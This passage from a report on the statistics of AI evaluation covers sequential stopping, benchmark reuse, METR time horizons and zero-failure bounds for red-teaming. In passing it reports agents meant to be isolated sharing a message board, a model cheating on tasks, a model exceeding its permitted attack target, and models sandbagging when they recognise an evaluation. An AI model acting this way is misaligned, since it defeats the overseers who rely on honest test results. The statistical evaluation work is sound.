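Starting every task from a fresh copy of the system removes the link between tasks, but resetting within a task changes what the test measures. Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's code environment once during each task but kept the conversation. Accuracy on the remaining turns rose slightly in tasks that had gone badly without a reset and fell substantially in tasks that had gone well. Some of this pattern may be chance, because they grouped the tasks by their scores in the run without a reset, and an unusually good or bad run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

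If an agent will keep its memory when deployed, the evaluator should let it do so in the test and count each whole session as one observation, even if the session contains 100 tasks. The evaluator also needs to check that runs are independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of it describe an evaluation in which supposedly isolated agents used a shared message board.

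### Why repeated looks raise false positives

Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares them after every batch of questions, stopping to declare a winner as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each comparison on its own has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one across several comparisons is higher. The table assumes batches of equal size and independent questions.

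| Looks | Chance of a false winner | Threshold that would keep it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

An evaluator who kept checking the results indefinitely would always end up declaring a winner. Early stopping also exaggerates real differences, because the evaluator stops when the leading model happens to be doing well.

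The last column gives thresholds that Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for *group sequential testing*, in which the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same stricter threshold at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the recorded answers of 206 vision-language models. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the benchmark's 14,400 questions. For pairs of models more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark.

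The sequential method found a significant difference in 76% of 1,000 pairs, while testing on a fixed sample of 1,200 questions found one in 55%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the sequential method could use all 14,400 questions.

Arviv and colleagues state that the method assumes independent observations and a preset number of looks. Their data don't fully meet the first assumption, since one of the six datasets has about 950 questions on at most 346 images. They also omit the correction for comparing many pairs of models, which a ranking would need.

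### Testing by betting

*Anytime-valid* tests allow the evaluator to check the results after every question and stop at any time. One way to build such a test is to imagine betting against the hypothesis that models A and B are equally good.

Like McNemar's test, this test counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss. A bettor starts with $1 and bets 20% of their current money on A each time, winning that amount if A is right and losing it if B is right. If the models are equally good, the bettor's money stays the same on average. The evaluator declares A better if the money ever reaches $20.

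If the models are equally good, a bettor who starts with $1 reaches $20 at most 5% of the time. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so if the bettor stops on reaching $20, the expected final amount is at most $1. If the probability of reaching $20 is P, then 20P ≤ 1, and P is at most 5%. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds however often the evaluator checks the results. The bettor may also change the stake, as long as each stake is set before the next result is known.

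Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. In an earlier example, A won ten of 12 such questions, and McNemar's test gave a significant result (3.9%). With a stake of 20%, the bettor would have only 1.2¹⁰ × 0.8² = $3.96, short of the $20 needed. Even the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight, two thirds of the money, would give only $18.38. If A's true share of wins is 70%, a stake of 20% takes about 49 of these questions to reach $20, because the logarithm of the money grows by an average of about 0.061 per question and ln 20 is about 3.0.

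Betting tests also fail if the questions are related. Suppose questions come in templates of five variants, and whichever model wins one variant wins all five. The bettor's money is then multiplied by 1.2⁵ = 2.49 or 0.8⁵ = 0.33, with equal probability. The average is 1.41, so the game is no longer fair and the 5% limit does not hold. Betting once per template, on its combined result, solves this. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for models that read financial charts. The test accounts for blocks and stops only between episodes.

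### Predicting the final result

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that loses less power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The evaluator plans an ordinary test with a maximum sample size. Each time the evaluator checks the results, they assume that there is no real difference and calculate the probability Q that the final test would reject that hypothesis, given the results so far. If Q exceeds a threshold, the evaluator stops and rejects the hypothesis.

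For an overall false-positive rate of 5%, they suggest running the final test at 4.75%, so Q starts at 0.0475. In simple cases, if there is no real difference, Q's expected value stays the same from one look to the next, like the bettor's money. The probability that Q ever reaches 0.95 is therefore at most 0.0475/0.95, or 5%. Holmes and Walker prefer to find the threshold by simulation, which allows a slightly lower value and also works when Q's expected value changes.

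In one simulation, a fixed-sample test detected a real effect 90% of the time. The predictive test, with a maximum of 510 observations, detected it 91% of the time, compared with 44% for a betting test. Stopping early reduced the sample size by about 20% to 25% on average when there was a real effect. The 44% figure doesn't reflect the betting test's main advantage, which is that the evaluator can keep collecting data after the planned end. The predictive method requires a maximum sample size and a way to simulate results when there is no difference. For related questions, the simulation would have to reproduce the dependence between their results.

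### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian method from the UK AI Security Institute. Its software, optstop, repeatedly updates a Bayesian interval, called a *credible interval*, for the model's average performance and stops the test when the interval is narrow enough. The default is a 97% interval. A second rule stops the test if more data barely narrow the interval any further.

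The argument for this approach is that Bayesian conclusions depend on the data and the prior, but not on why the evaluator stopped. This is correct within the statistical model, but it doesn't guarantee that 97% of such intervals will contain the true value in practice. In a simulation with moderate differences between questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data and says the method guarantees the width of the interval, not its coverage.

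Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. With a target width of 5 points, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most, so the later trials added little to those runs. Because both scores came from the same run, the comparison does not show how close they were to performance on new questions.

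The method assumes that the observations in each group are exchangeable and that the questions appear in random order. Many question sets start with easy questions. If accuracy falls steadily from 95% on the first of 200 questions to 25% on the last, the true average is 60%, but an evaluator who stops after 60 questions will report about 84%. Shuffling prevents this, although the Institute's testing framework, inspect_ai, does not shuffle by default. The turns of a conversation can't be shuffled because they have to stay in order, and shuffling doesn't make variants of one template independent.

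When a dangerous ability is rare, a run of failures can also make the interval misleadingly narrow. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it in separate tests.

### Using the same test set again and again

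While early stopping affects one comparison, reusing a test set can affect every later version of a model, because the developer learns something about the test answers from each score. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, as earlier sections showed, and the inflation can be much larger if the developer also combines information from the scores.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits sets of random answers, learning only the total score of each. The developer reverses every set that scores below 50% and then takes a majority vote. Each set now agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. After k submissions on n questions, the vote's expected score is about

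$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Scores requested | Best single set | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The usual margin of error for 1,000 questions is ±3 points, so the 60% after 100 submissions looks highly significant. With only 100 questions, 100 submissions would be enough to reach 79%.

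Few developers would do this deliberately, but keeping every change that raises the score and undoing the others has a similar effect. As with tuning, the real inflation should usually be smaller because the versions share mistakes.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a partial solution in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has free access to one dataset but can check each model against a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

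1. Calculate the model's score on both datasets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, return the score on the first dataset.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison so that the developer cannot work out the exact holdout score from whether it crossed the threshold.

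Suppose each dataset has 1,000 questions and the threshold is 4 points. If the developer builds the majority vote from 100 random sets on the first dataset, the vote will score about 60% on that dataset and 50% on the holdout. The difference exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm returns a score near 50%, which shows the overfitting. If a model scores 71% on the first dataset and 70% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 71%, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout answers.

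The required size of the holdout grows only with the logarithm of the number of models checked, but roughly with the square root of the budget, so the method works best when most checks find no overfitting. The first dataset should be a separate development set rather than the training data, because large neural networks often score far higher on their training data than on new data, and these gaps would use up the budget quickly. The guarantee also assumes independent cases and needs far more of them than most small test sets contain. With a few hundred questions, it is better to keep the final test set unused until development ends, and to write new questions if development resumes.

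### Which remedy answers which problem?

| Problem | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Results drift or persist over time | Autocorrelation formula or block bootstrap | Needs a sequence much longer than its memory |
| Turns or tasks share a session | Resample whole sessions, or start each task afresh | Needs many separate sessions |
| The evaluator stops when one model is ahead | Group sequential, betting or predictive test | Related questions still cause false positives unless the test allows for them |
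| The evaluator stops when the estimate is precise | Bayesian stopping with shuffled questions | Coverage can be below the stated level |
| Developers reuse the test set | New test questions or a reusable holdout | New questions cost money, and a reusable holdout must be large |

These remedies can't replace one another. Suppose a team tests two versions of an agent that keeps its memory, and wants to stop as soon as one is clearly better. It should give both versions the same series of tasks, clear their memories before each series, and place one bet per series. That controls the false-positive rate for this comparison. If the team then uses the results to improve the agent, it will need new tasks to measure how much better the next version is.

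## How do capability and safety conclusions change with more evidence?

More testing changes conclusions about safety much more slowly than conclusions about capability. Capability claims usually rest on successes, and one genuine success shows that a system can do something. Safety claims usually rest on an absence of failures, and a hundred independent tests without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of almost 3%.

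### Time horizons with few long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's capability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The agent usually finishes several times faster, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent can work alone.

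METR runs each agent six times on every task in a suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where b sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then $h/4^{1/b}$. With b = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of only about one hour.

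METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. This uncertainty is larger for strong agents because they mostly fail on long tasks, of which the suite has few. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper end and attributed it to the shortage of long tasks. The same post reports that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. Longer tasks are unlikely to be easier in general, so this difference probably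 depends on which tasks fell in each range.

By May 2026, the best agents had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Six runs on each of five tasks give 30 results, but these provide little more evidence than one run on each task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success probabilities on the tasks with mixed results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.78. With that correlation, the 30 results provide about as much evidence as six independent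 ones.

Another forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, shows how much a lack of long tasks can affect an estimate. It estimates what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model had already reached the top score on ten benchmarks of shorter tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour. That interval looks reasonably narrow only because the calculation treats the assumed failures as data.

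Very easy tasks can distort the estimate too. If a strong agent fails a one-minute task, a steep curve can't fit that failure, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two.

METR's earlier time-horizon estimates held up fairly well when it enlarged its task suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within their old intervals. This is a modest check, because both suites draw on the same collections of tasks.

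### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

More tasks would narrow these intervals, but they would not settle the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also depends on how cheating is scored. The model often cheated, and METR (2026) considered three ways to score those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

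The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs, because each rule estimates a different quantity. Scoring cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes tasks as intended, which matters to a user who needs honest work. It may understate what the agent could do if it did not cheat. Scoring cheating as success measures how often the agent passes the scoring program, whether or not it did the work.

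Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It would also overstate the agent's ability if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Adding a few long tasks that leave no opportunity to cheat would help more than adding a hundred with the same weaknesses as the existing ones.

METR's tracker added no model between 8 May and early September 2026. A larger update followed on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report says this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

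The update includes much longer tasks than the old suite, which could not have supported an estimate of a week. It also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and these narrowed the conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks whose results a program can check, and adding more tasks of that kind would not have revealed this limit.

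### Ten attempts on one network

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can attack a simulated computer network, called a *range*, from start to finish. In April 2026, a model completed one range in three of ten runs. In May, a later saved version of the model completed it in six of ten.

The success rate doubled, but the exact 95% intervals run from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second. *Fisher's exact test* compares them directly. It takes the total of nine successes in 20 runs as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly. If the versions were equally good, the older one would get three or fewer of the nine successes with probability

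$$\frac{\sum_{x=0}^{3}\binom{10}{x}\binom{10}{9-x}}{\binom{20}{9}}=0.185 .$$

An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so p is about 0.37. The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence of it. If the proportions stayed the same, p would be 0.11 with 20 runs of each version and 0.04 with 30.

Even 30 runs of each version would only show which one is better at attacking this network. The newer version might have learned to get past one obstacle that other networks don't contain, so a claim about attacking networks in general needs tests on more ranges.

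If the April runs were genuine, three successes are enough to show that the model could complete the range, even though the improvement is in doubt.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of p and an evaluator runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{up}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

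The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. With 100 clean tests, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. (This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the end of the two-sided exact interval.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur defines the *false-certification probability* as the chance that an unsafe model passes without a failure. The first three rows of the table use the sizes of existing test sets. The smallest of these, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts.

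| Prompts, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

A developer who sees no failures in 313 prompts has decent evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost none against a rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer would need about 2,995 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the lower rate. Even that rate would mean about 1,000 failures for a service that receives a million such requests.

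The 73% is not the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Kaur therefore compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^{520}.$$

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this factor is 0.07, and someone who started with even odds would now give the higher rate a 7% probability. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

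A single failure in 520 prompts can even be reassuring. A failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%. But when the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate. Kaur's calculation shows that, contrary to the complaint that clean benchmark results are worthless, they can be strong evidence about common failures, though the evidence weakens as failures become rarer.

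One failure also raises the rule of three's upper bound from 3/n to roughly 4.7/n, and a second raises it to roughly 6.3/n. With one failure, showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 prompts. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the exact version of this bound to test control software that learned by trial and error. They restart the simulator from a new random state before every run, which makes the runs independent. They also count a run as a failure if the software does not achieve its goal, because software that stops immediately would otherwise pass without breaking a safety rule. Evaluators of language-model agents face the same difficulty, since an agent that cannot get far in a task will rarely do anything harmful in it.

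### Related prompts and repeated samples

The bound assumes independent tests, but benchmarks often include several versions of each prompt. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates with ten versions each. In the table, each template is assumed to have its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The average rate in the middle column is 1 in 1,000.

| Intraclass correlation | Chance of a clean result at 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean result |
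|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.34% |
| 1 | 74% | 0.99% |

In the last row, all ten versions of a prompt give the same result, so the test provides as much information as 300 independent prompts. Dividing 3,000 by the design effect gives a rough answer, but it would put the chance in the second row at 21% instead of 12%. This is because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the probability of seeing *no* failures depends on the whole distribution. Kaur therefore recommends modeling the grouping, as here, rather than putting an effective sample size into the exact formula.

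The same prompt can also produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers.

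For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the most common label among the 20 answers 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer was also one of the 20 answers that determined the most common label, or one of five when the temperature was fixed.

Some of the disagreement comes from the labelling. When Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature 0, the labelling model assigned them mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts. Labels were also far less stable for requests for copyrighted text, which many people would not consider serious harms, than for other requests. When Larsen merged partial help with either refusal or compliance, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 25% to between 11% and 18%.

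Whether testing each prompt once is enough depends on the claim. For estimating the average failure rate over many prompts, one answer per prompt is usually the best use of a fixed number of runs, as an earlier section explained. Larsen's conclusion that one test is not enough holds for claims about a *particular* prompt, because one refusal is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, a single test will miss this 90% of the time, and an evaluator needs 29 tests to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%.

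The most common label is also a poor standard for safety, because a prompt that succeeds in eight of 20 attempts would count as refused even though attackers can try again. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get it was two.

### Missing denominators

These calculations are possible only if a developer reports how many tests it ran. In what Kaur calls a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, only one harm rate came with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the reports gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret the numbers.

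Even an exact count can use the wrong unit. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four failures among 328 prompts, which implies a failure rate between 0.3% and 3.1% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not say how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the report.

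A few runs without a failure can show that a model has improved, but it takes many more to show that its failure rate is close to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If the runs were independent, even ten would be convincing evidence of improvement, because a model that still failed 48% of the time would have only a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. But ten clean runs would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on Astra's failure rate, while 1,000 would lower it to 0.3%.

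*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system with more users has more opportunities to fail, so a count of incidents after release does not measure risk by itself. The count should be divided by the amount of use. Ten reported incidents in 1,000 sessions is a rate 10,000 times higher than ten in ten million.

The denominator of a failure rate must also contain the right kind of case. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users are not trying to cause harm. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Without that comparison, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only on prompts like those in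 the benchmark.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are rare enough. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures on 100,000 independent prompts lowers its odds against the lower rate by less than half.

One way around this is to measure how close each prompt comes to producing a failure. For a short, specified output, an evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of that output without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator can then extrapolate from the largest of these chances to a larger set of prompts.

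Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the following invented results. The last two rows continue the pattern.

| Chance that a prompt produces the output | Prompts at or above it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 (extrapolated) |
| 1 in 100 | 1 of 100,000 (extrapolated) |

Sampling each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly show no failure. But the pattern suggests that 100,000 prompts would include one that causes a failure about once in 100 attempts, and a user who found that prompt could repeat it.

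The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. It will be too pessimistic if no prompt can raise the chance above 1 in 1,000, and too optimistic if some users find a kind of attack the test did not include. Related prompts also make the forecast less reliable, because the most dangerous ones may all be versions of one template.

An evaluator can check the method by fitting the pattern to 1,000 prompts and predicting the highest chance among another 10,000, keeping all prompts from the same template in the same set. If the predictions are repeatedly accurate, they support extrapolating to ten times as many similar prompts. They give much less support to a forecast for a million prompts, which the evaluator has no results to check against.

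### Showing that a capability is absent

A single success can establish a capability if it is genuine. The evaluator has to rule out that the agent exploited a faulty scoring program, found the answer online or received help, and should try to reproduce the result. One success is little evidence of reliability, but an attacker who can make many attempts may not need a reliable attack.

Failures to find a capability are harder to interpret. If an agent's true success rate on the network range were 30%, a single run would miss the ability 70% of the time. Nine independent runs would reduce the chance of missing it to about 4%. This calculation assumes the evaluator gives the agent suitable tools and instructions and enough time. With a poor setup, the success rate might be zero, and then no number of runs would reveal the ability.

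Kaur therefore asks how well a testing procedure separates models with the dangerous behaviour from acceptable ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the procedure produces the behaviour in a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. An unsuccessful attempt multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, one unsuccessful attempt divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.85$, even five unsuccessful attempts would provide slightly less evidence than that one attempt, because the procedure works on almost every model. A high attack success rate therefore does not guarantee that a failed attack is strong evidence.

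If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, all 100 count here as one attempt. A second attempt requires a fresh start, preferably by someone else.

The evaluator can estimate $q_1$ by running the procedure on a model already known to have the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the model known to have the capability does not.

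Repeated campaigns help only if they can fail for different reasons. If each campaign independently has a 10% chance of missing a real capability, the chance that three all miss it is 0.1%. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a missing tool or a short time limit, the chance stays at 10% however many campaigns the evaluator runs. The evaluator would then learn more by changing the tools, the testers and the time allowed than by running the same test another hundred times.
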